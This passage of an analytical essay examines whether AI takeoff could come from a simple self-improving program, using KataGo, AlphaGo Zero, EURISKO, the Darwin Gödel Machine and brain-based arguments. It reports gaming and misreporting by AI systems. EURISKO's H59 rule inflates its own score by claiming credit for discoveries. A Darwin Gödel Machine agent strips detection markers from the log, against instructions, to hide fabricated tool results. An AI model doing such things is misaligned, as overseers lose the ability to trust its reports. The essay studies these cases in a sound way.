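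People can also do better against KataGo in ordinary play than its reputation suggests. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, lost his first game against it and won the next two. Experts using the cyclic attack had beaten KataGo years earlier, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that Shin was the first human to do so. Shin had a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), and five hours on his clock, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but two stones may be roughly what separates the best human from the program under those conditions.

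So a program can be superhuman against nearly every opponent and still have a weakness that an amateur would spot. This is some reason to doubt that a program trained in a closed simulation would be reliably superhuman outside it. But people couldn't safely count on such a weakness for protection, because the attackers had a fixed copy of KataGo to practise on, and opponents of a secret program that kept changing would not.

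### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to their debate about whether a single AI system could advance far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which MIRI published, that the result favoured his side. People had accumulated Go knowledge over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without using any of it. As he understood Hanson's view, the main barriers to rapid progress were supposed to be the need for such knowledge and for many specialised components from other companies, but DeepMind had needed little of either.

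Yudkowsky also pointed out that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in two years, with no AI redesigning itself. He admitted losing money betting against progress this fast. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but thought that if progress had to be slow and piecemeal even for general AI, a narrow AI should not have improved this way.

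Hanson replied that the question was whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He counted AlphaGo Zero among the many simple, general tools in computer science that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most real problems, he argued, still need complicated combinations of such tools, in which the details matter more than the overall design. The best evidence would therefore be how complex the strongest *broad* systems turn out to be.

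Later Go programs weaken Yudkowsky's argument in two ways. First, DeepMind's lead did not last, because outsiders had built several superhuman programs by 2019. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo beat two of these after training for the equivalent of 513 days on one graphics processor, which a small team could afford. Second, KataGo got part of its efficiency from some human knowledge of Go that its developers put back in. For example, its inputs mark stones that an opponent can capture in a "ladder", a zigzag sequence that beginners learn early but AlphaGo Zero learned only late in its training.

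Hanson was right that a single narrow task is weak evidence about general ability. But the broad systems that came later, large language models, don't fit his picture well. Each uses one fairly uniform network for a wide range of tasks, whereas he expected a complicated assembly of parts. He also estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, which now looks far too long. His view of accumulated knowledge held up better, since language models learn from a huge amount of human writing.

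### Mathematics and programming

Since then, developers have extended this kind of training from board games to mathematics and programming. A language model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this method had raised the score of its model R1-Zero on a difficult American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without any worked solutions to imitate.

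The method suits some tasks better than others, depending on how many of Go's features they share.

| Feature | Go | Formal proofs | Software | Choosing a research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast trials | Yes | Yes, with a proof checker | Usually, by running the code | No, a trial can take months |
| Clear result | A winner | A valid or invalid proof | Passed or failed tests, which can miss faults | Often in dispute for years |
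| Difficulty that keeps pace | The program's own copy | Needs a supply of suitable problems | Needs a supply of suitable tasks | No |

The last feature matters because training needs successes to build on. If a model solves a certain problem once in a thousand attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that 16 attempts will all fail. In self-play, where the opponents are evenly matched, the chance of losing 16 games in a row is about 1 in 65,000. Without such an opponent, developers need a steady supply of difficult problems that the model can sometimes solve. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's approach to proofs that a computer can check, generates variations on a difficult problem and learns from those first.

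Programming is also harder than Go to learn from random attempts. Random moves in Go always lead to a result, but a program that typed random characters would have about a 1 in 10^59 chance of producing a particular 30-character line of code. R1-Zero could learn from its successes only because it began as a language model already trained on a vast amount of mathematics and code. The "Zero" in its name means that this last stage of training used no worked solutions.

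This kind of learning now covers a large part of mathematics and programming, a much wider range than three board games, and it has helped AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. But the systems that benefit are already general and came after many weaker versions, so this progress fits the research-driven route better. A small program that started from nothing, as AlphaGo Zero did, would still have no way to get its first successes at most of this work.

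For tasks without an automatic check, such as writing essays or research plans, developers can train a second model as a grader, which can quickly score almost anything. However, a model that trains against a fixed grader is much like the program that trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It may learn to produce work that gets top marks from the grader but that any competent person would reject.

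## EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine: programs that rewrite themselves

AlphaGo Zero improved its network but not its learning procedure, which people had written. On the simple-program route, a program also has to improve the way it improves. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 and worked on it until about 1984. It wrote new rules for itself, including rules about writing rules. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 edits the code around a language model. Both programs made themselves measurably better, and for both we can estimate how much of the necessary intelligence came from elsewhere.

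### How EURISKO changed its own rules

EURISKO grew out of an earlier program of Lenat's called AM, which explored mathematics using *heuristics*, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. AM started from simple ideas about sets. According to Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), it worked its way up to prime numbers and a famous conjecture about writing even numbers as sums of primes. But AM could not invent new heuristics, and Lenat at first blamed this for its eventual failure. He therefore made heuristics one of the subjects EURISKO could explore.

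EURISKO stored everything it knew in one format, a named record with many labelled entries called slots (Lenat, 1983). There was a record for each mathematical operation, each weapon in a war game and each heuristic. A heuristic's slots held when it applied, what it did and a score for its worth, from 0 to 1,000. Since heuristics had the same format as everything else, one heuristic could examine another, copy it and change the copy.

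Lenat gives the example of a heuristic called H12. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded, as H12 had. H12's quick test for relevance joined several conditions with AND, and a third heuristic made a new version that joined them with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often, because one condition was now enough, but it was actually relevant no more often than before.

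EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another was never to generalise the quick relevance test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It permanently kept the rule about AND and OR, and a variant of the one about the relevance test.

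This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because EURISKO became less likely to make one kind of mistake when it changed itself. However, a rule against one bad change does little to help a program find good ones.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could search all the designs. The battles needed little skill, and the better fleet usually won.

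Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated battles between the new version and earlier ones, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules, which guided its next changes.

EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about twenty large ships. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent sank fifteen of EURISKO's ships and lost five. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. It had reused a general rule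 from the year before, that the best design is usually almost, but not quite, extreme.

Lenat did a lot of the work himself. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he reviewed the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The program ran for 1,300 hours, so he must have done this roughly a hundred times. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO" and thought that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he recognised the value of some it had overlooked and caught errors that would have wasted huge amounts of time.

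A faster computer would therefore have helped less than one might expect. On a machine a thousand times faster, Lenat would have had to review the results every 43 seconds or let errors accumulate.

The game also had the features that made Go suitable for self-play, and earlier fleets served as the opponents. Lenat says EURISKO mostly found loopholes. For example, damage to a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did not affect the fighting.

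Its results in other subjects were more mixed. In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. About 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, after a human expert decided that it was working at too low a level of detail and Lenat's team changed this.

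### A rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat's team was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was difficult to prevent because the rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat's solution was a small section of code that the rest of the program could not change. If a program can rewrite how it scores itself, raising the score may be easier than improving, so it must be unable to change at least one part of the loop.

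EURISKO couldn't successfully redesign another part of itself, the procedure for choosing and carrying out tasks. Lenat had stored this procedure as ordinary records so that the program could change it, but he reports that its attempts "always resulted in bugs", partly because it contained too little knowledge about programming. EURISKO occasionally improved its own code, for instance by learning to replace a slow test of whether two things are equal with a faster, stricter one. But most such changes were useless or harmful, and a seed AI would have to be very good at improving its own code.

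### Why EURISKO ran out of improvements

Lenat came to think that AM had worked largely because of a lucky match between mathematics and Lisp, the programming language he wrote it in. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so small blind changes to their definitions often produced something useful. For example, AM's definition of a set of sets checked that something was a set and that each of its members was a set. By replacing "set" with "list", AM got a definition of a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea.

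As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of changes rarely produced anything meaningful. Heuristics were even harder to change usefully, since their conditions and actions could each take more than a page of code. When the first versions of EURISKO changed a heuristic, the result was almost always useless.

Lenat spent years breaking the heuristics into smaller pieces, each with its own slot and a narrow purpose. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good rules again. But this helped only while the slots suited the subject, so the difficulty moved from finding new rules to finding a language in which good rules were short. On average, EURISKO needed one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. It could sometimes invent these, but Lenat's team had worked out many of them by hand.

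*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a later analysis by Lenat and Brown, also stresses the role of representation and asks where the meaning of a program's discoveries "really resides". Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, describes a case in which much of the meaning came from Lenat. One AM heuristic converted any two lists of the same length into the same standard list. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers", which let AM move on to arithmetic. However, the heuristic could recognise only a few simple relationships between lists, and it could not work on any of the concepts it produced. AM used it only once. Haase concluded that discovery stops unless a program can use its new concepts to form further ones.

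These explanations are plausible, but they rest mostly on Lenat's own experience and Haase's partial reconstruction. Dietterich, the sceptic whom GiveWell interviewed in 2014, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. So it is hard to say how far EURISKO would have got with better slots, more computing power or less help.

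### Three lessons from the same program

Lenat concluded that programs like EURISKO learn slowly because they know too little. His next project was Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense knowledge that people would enter by hand until the system knew enough to learn by reading and asking questions. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) presents it as a remedy for software that fails whenever it encounters something its builders did not foresee.

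Hanson found this lesson persuasive in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. If an AI's abilities depend mainly on how much it knows, redesigning its own architecture will gain it little, and a sudden takeoff by that method is less likely.

Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO lacked insight, the kind of abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. In his view, it was so much weaker than its human designer that it could improve itself only a little before it "runs out of steam and flatlines". He expected a more sophisticated AI to make improvements large enough to lead to others, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.5 more, 100 improvements produce only 100 more before the process dies out. If the average is slightly above one, the process keeps growing. Yudkowsky therefore thought self-improvement was very likely either to stall or to explode.

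EURISKO's history can't settle the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because both had a reason to expect the program to stall. Its stalling is evidence against the crudest simple-program story, in which a weak program gets through the early stages alone. It is weaker evidence against a seed AI, which would start with more understanding.

Lenat's view that EURISKO needed more knowledge looks better now than his plan to enter that knowledge by hand. Language models are useful in large part because they know vastly more than EURISKO did, but they acquired that knowledge by training on text. Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc to arrive well before any that could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky was right that a huge amount of hand-entered knowledge would do little without good learning algorithms, though he gave too little weight to the knowledge itself.

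### The Gödel machine

A self-changing program could avoid EURISKO's harmful edits by making only changes it had proved useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a program, the Gödel machine, in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code and its goal, and systematically searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of its code once it proves that the rewrite would serve the goal better than continuing to search. The design has remained theoretical because such proofs are practically impossible to find for useful changes. For example, giving a programming assistant a tool for running tests might help or confuse it, depending on how it was trained and what it is working on. No one knows how to prove in advance which will happen, but it is easy to find out by trying the tool.

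### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system begins with one *coding agent*, a language model inside a scaffold that lets it read, write and run code. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffold gave it only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The agent could edit the scaffold but not the model. Each round of the main experiment went as follows:

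1. The system chose a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the log of a task it had failed, and suggested one general improvement.
3. The parent wrote that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents then attempted another 140.
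5. Every agent that could still edit code went into the archive, even if it had scored worse than its parent.

About half of the new agents passed this last condition. To choose parents, the system gave each agent in the archive a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves half of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This keeps it from building only on one successful family. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

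### How much the self-editing helped

The researchers tested agents on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the SWE-bench sample had risen from 20 to 50 per cent, about the same as the score of the best openly available agent whose results others had checked. On a small sample of Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full set it rose only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, probably in part because the agent that scores highest of many on a small sample tends to have been lucky.

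Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the loop removed or changed, which shows what each part contributed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

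When the starting agent made all the changes, there was no recursion, because the improved agents made none. SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the full system's gain. Recursion accounts for the other 11 points, and for 10 of the 24 points gained on Polyglot. It seems to have had a real effect, but most of the gain came from a fixed agent trying many changes and keeping an archive. The system made almost no progress without the archive.

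A SWE-bench run with the full system took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for a run without self-improvement or without the archive. The full system cost about $275 per round, and most rounds produced no new best agent.

### Scaffold and model

The changes that led to the best agents were sensible and fairly ordinary, and a human programmer could have suggested them. The system added a tool that replaced a specific piece of text, so the agent no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. It also had the agent make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one.

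None of this changed the language model's knowledge or reasoning ability. To check how much the improvements depended on the model, the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the SWE-bench scaffolds. It scored 19 per cent with the original scaffold and 59.5 per cent with the improved one. The new model did no better than the old one until it had good tools, so the original scaffold had been limiting both models.

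The results on Polyglot were almost the reverse. OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks in that experiment, and the run raised its score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 32 per cent with the original scaffold. The improved scaffold added only 1.3 points for that model and 1.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but such small gains suggest that much of what the system found was specific to o3-mini.

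A scaffold can therefore waste a model's ability or let the model use it fully. Once the model is using its full ability, further changes to the scaffold probably bring much smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model inside their system limits it, and leave open whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. At the time, their best agent still scored below the best private agents, which teams of experts had built by hand.

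When o1 suggested improvements, it could see the hidden tests that decided whether a task counted as solved, so it might have passed on answers and inflated the scores. The researchers read the logs and changes and found no sign of this. The agents also did better on benchmark tasks they had not trained on, which copied answers would not explain.

### Gaming the evaluation

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a long session, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers' code put special markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use.

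One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still invent results without being detected. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately, for instance by deleting made-up tool use from the model's output.

Lenat had stopped H59 by protecting part of the code. Here, the detection code was already hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, and one agent still defeated it by changing the evidence it relied on. Hiding the code did help, since the researchers saw more gaming when the agents could read it. The researchers could catch this case by comparing a suspicious score with a short, readable change to the code. That would be much harder if the system made thousands of changes a day or changed the numbers inside a neural network.

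### Later self-editing agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its own procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept this procedure fixed to save money, because comparing search procedures could require many complete runs. Some other systems remove part of this restriction. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as able to edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and reports that they made gains in several subjects.

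*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes other variations. Gödel Agent changes its code in memory while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent improves its scaffold, especially its tools, in the middle of a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents partly by how well their descendants do. This addresses a weakness in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. An agent that scores 45 per cent may be a dead end, while one that scores 35 per cent may have a flexible design that later agents can build on.

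These are improvements in how to search for better code, and they don't by themselves make the language model better at thinking of changes. Gains from the scaffold would therefore still tend to level off once the model could use its abilities fully. The same applies to systems that evolve other programs, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

To go further, a system would have to change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero changed the weights, but people designed the procedure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training code and produce a new model, but they left this for later because training is expensive and complicated. If testing one new training method cost $1 million, 80 rounds would cost $80 million, mostly spent on ideas that didn't work. Small test models would be cheaper, but a method that works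 on a small model can fail on a large one. A system that was good at developing training methods would be doing much the same work as an AI company's research staff.

### Where the intelligence came from

Most of EURISKO's intelligence came from Lenat. He supplied the starting concepts and heuristics, found a format in which changes could succeed, and repeatedly removed bad rules. The program contributed extensive searching and some ideas that no player had tried. It stalled because it understood too little of its own code to keep making useful changes without him.

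The Darwin Gödel Machine needed no such supervision during a run, which is a major advance. But its improvements came from language models that companies had already trained at great expense on human writing and code. Even the starting agent could understand an unfamiliar software project and write a new feature for it, although its small, simple scaffold could make the system look like a weak program improving itself. The agent already had the kind of general ability that Karnofsky expected to come before useful self-improvement.

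The same loop might go much further with a far better model, especially if the model could also improve its successor. Such a takeoff might even be sudden, but it would still fit the research-driven route because it would begin with a capable general system that had many predecessors.

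## The human brain: is there a simple core of intelligence?

The best evidence for the simple-program route comes from biology, because EURISKO stalled and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on a language model that took a lot of compute to train. The human brain can learn physics, law or accounting, none of which existed when it evolved, and it runs on about 20 watts. If a short algorithm accounts for most of this ability, someone might discover it and run it on an ordinary computer.

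### From chimpanzees to humans

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare human brains with those of chimpanzees. Both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" part that would explain why they can build nuclear reactors and land on the moon while chimpanzees use twigs to fish for termites. The wiring differs somewhat, and the human prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger.

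Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, so Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a smooth change in the brain led to a huge change in what our ancestors could do. They call this a threshold effect and compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky had already done with self-improvement. If a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to an average of 0.99 in the next generation, the reaction dies out within 1,000 generations. If each leads to 1.01 instead, there are about 21 million neutrons after 1,000 generations. The atoms behave the same way in both piles, but the second has a little more uranium.

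An AI might likewise improve slowly for years while remaining nearly useless, then become far more capable after one more small change. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know where the threshold is. In humans it might have been communication, abstract concepts, or several abilities that all had to be good enough at once. In AI the missing piece might be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

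Size alone looks like a poor candidate for the simple core of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released about four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That increase is like going from a chimpanzee-sized brain to a human-sized one five or six times in a row. The comparison is rough because parameters aren't brain cells. Still, language models improved enormously over those years, and the intermediate versions were good enough to sell.

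Christiano thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans has more to do with what evolution selected for than with intelligence. In a passage that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all of these, but natural selection would not have favoured them. Similarly, a breeder who selects dogs for their coats might go a century without producing a good sheepdog, then get one within a few generations of starting to select for herding. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early and build moderately useful systems before very powerful ones.

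Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a fairly small number of genetic changes turned an animal adapted to chimpanzee life into one that could eventually build a nuclear plant. Changes with such wide effects therefore exist, he argued, and AI developers might come across one too. This is a good argument that such changes exist, but Christiano's argument is about what developers would find first. His argument fails only if developers are likely to overlook a simple and powerful change for a long time.

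Ngo thinks they might. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in *Perceptrons* (1969). Ngo also describes how culture could have become valuable quite abruptly. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners before somebody gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it lasts for about twenty, and at 99 per cent for about a hundred. Steady improvements in memory or attention could therefore do little for culture at first and a great deal later.

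Ngo gave a 40 per cent probability to explanations of this kind, in which culture is of little use to a species until it has other abilities. He gave 45 per cent to the possibility that culture would have been useful but was hard for evolution to select for, partly because language needs both a speaker and a listener. He gave the other 15 per cent to cultural skills simply being complex. Ngo admits that these estimates are very rough, and they don't strongly favour either side of the question.

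Hanson attributes human success mostly to culture. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he cites Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which argues that humans became dominant mainly because they could store knowledge and behaviour in culture, and that they advanced much faster once this ability passed a certain threshold. In his live debate with Yudkowsky in June 2011, Hanson imagined giving some people better-designed brains and isolating them in a forest. He expected the rest of humanity to outcompete them because of everything it had already accumulated.

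If Hanson is right, much of the gap between chimpanzees and humans comes from the knowledge humans share rather than from differences between individual brains. A person who grew up alone would not build a nuclear reactor. Hanson also points out that computers have long been able to share knowledge easily, and language models start with a large share of what humanity has written. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI.

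Yudkowsky had already asked, in his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he outlines in *New report*, how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually cleverer and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. Both contribute, but nobody knows in what proportions. The chimpanzee argument supports the simple-program route only if individual cleverness accounts for a large part of the gap.

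### What the brain's design suggests

A brain that uses 20 watts needs about 3,500 kilowatt-hours for its first twenty years, roughly the electricity a European household uses in one year. So general intelligence does not inherently require a data centre's worth of energy. But this figure leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain's design, and today's chips may need far more energy than brain cells to do the same work.

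The brain's design also has to fit in the human genome, which has room for about 750 megabytes of information and describes the whole body. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. Even if the entire genome described the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 16,000 connections, so it can't list them individually. It can hold only rules for growing a brain and for learning, and experience has to determine much of the wiring.

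Byrnes goes further in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts with random settings. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Similar tissue handles sight, speech and planning. In people born blind, areas that normally handle sight take on other work, such as reading Braille.

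Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let someone write a program that could do whatever the cortex does, including inventing new sciences and running companies. Nobody has written such a program, so he concludes that at least one important idea about learning is still undiscovered.

That doesn't show that the idea is simple. A 750-megabyte design could be extremely complicated. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that the brain might rely on something like twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the essay, thinks the brain is probably much more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch.

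Hanson told Open Philanthropy that the brain seems to consist of many different modules and that a single mental task may use a lot of them. The more modules there are, the less an improvement to any one of them helps. If a task takes equal time in each of fifty modules, doubling the speed of one cuts the total time by only 1 per cent. Hanson thinks intelligence is like an economy in this respect. Google's advances in software gave it a big advantage in its own industry but not in farming or construction.

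Open Philanthropy's staff thought it more plausible that a few insights would help an AI *learn* to do many things than directly make it better at all of them. The finished system might then be as complicated as Hanson expects, even though a simple algorithm produced it. For example, a language model's training procedure is short compared with the network it produces, which has billions of parameters that nobody set by hand. An adult brain could likewise have many modules, most of them produced by one learning algorithm, though many may have evolved separately.

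### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools developers add. His example of what they can't do is write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can too, and he expects it to be a new kind of AI that learns much as the brain does. In 2025 he guessed that it would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

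In Byrnes's scenario, researchers test brain-like algorithms on toy problems and publish the results, which attract little attention because language models can do far more. Eventually one of the algorithms starts to do impressive intellectual work that language models can't. He thinks it would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to get from there to superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years, which is also his upper limit for the length of this stage. At the lower limit, a single training run would get all the way to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which language models need millions of person-years of research to make the same progress.

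He also expects the new AI to need very little compute. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could also train one from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip. At their full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, these would finish in just over three weeks, close to his estimate of a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford this.

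Byrnes expects the last stage to be so short mainly because of the simple core itself and because a brain-like AI would not get its abilities by imitating people. Imitation makes language models useful early, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did, so it would be useless for most of its development. Once it could reach human-level understanding, it could go further with more training and little new research. Byrnes contrasts the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language with its own grammar with a language model that had never seen grammatical text, which he thinks would not invent grammar.

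Developers could also improve on the brain in many easy ways, such as by adding neurons, running the program faster and making copies that pool what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would be much easier to use once someone understood the basic algorithm.

The resulting AI could learn anything it didn't already know. Byrnes imagines asking a million fast copies of it about cryptocurrency, which happened to be missing from their training. They spend a day on it, which for them is months or years of reading and experimenting, and end up understanding it better than any human expert.

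This takeoff doesn't need recursive self-improvement. To explain why, Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. On the research-driven route, recalcitrance is high and rising, but AIs that do research increase optimisation power faster than recalcitrance rises. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right idea, so a few people would be enough to improve the AI. The AI might then start to do AI research, but he thinks this would only shorten an already short takeoff.

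He expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases a weaker version. With such low computing costs, a team wouldn't need early revenue, and its engineers could achieve more by improving the AI than by turning it into a product.

A common objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies worth a lot of money, but gives examples of simple ideas that came surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize. Nobody had found a proof when he wrote in 2025, and he guesses that finding one is just hard. He adds that a hard problem can have a simple solution, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover.

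### Whether a weaker version would come first

In reply, Greenblatt applies Christiano's argument to Byrnes's new kind of AI. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, somebody will have a worse version, which might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain to learn the same things. A small team couldn't afford to run it, but a company that already had huge data centres for language models could. Greenblatt therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

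Language models have followed this pattern. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes reports that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, an algorithm that was initially a thousand times too expensive would become affordable in 20 months to two and a half years.

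Byrnes expects researchers to make a brain-like algorithm efficient while it still looks unimportant, because nobody would run a year-long test when they could first spend a few months speeding up the algorithm. This is plausible for a small team with little money. But if early results looked promising, a large company would have a strong incentive to try the inefficient version immediately.

Developers could also make the new AI useful sooner by combining it with a language model or training it partly on human text, and Greenblatt expects them to. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means, and Byrnes doubts that she would learn faster if part of her brain made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another, and that developers only need to find some way to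 use the data. The history of Go supports Greenblatt, since DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on human games and later learned to do without them.

Another commenter argued that evolution could not have produced an algorithm that was useless until it was complete, because evolution works by small steps and each part must have helped when it first appeared. Someone else replied that people might not assemble the parts in the same order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but a person who copied one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Byrnes accepts that early versions would perform worse, but he thinks they would be worse than language models until near the end, so few people would notice them.

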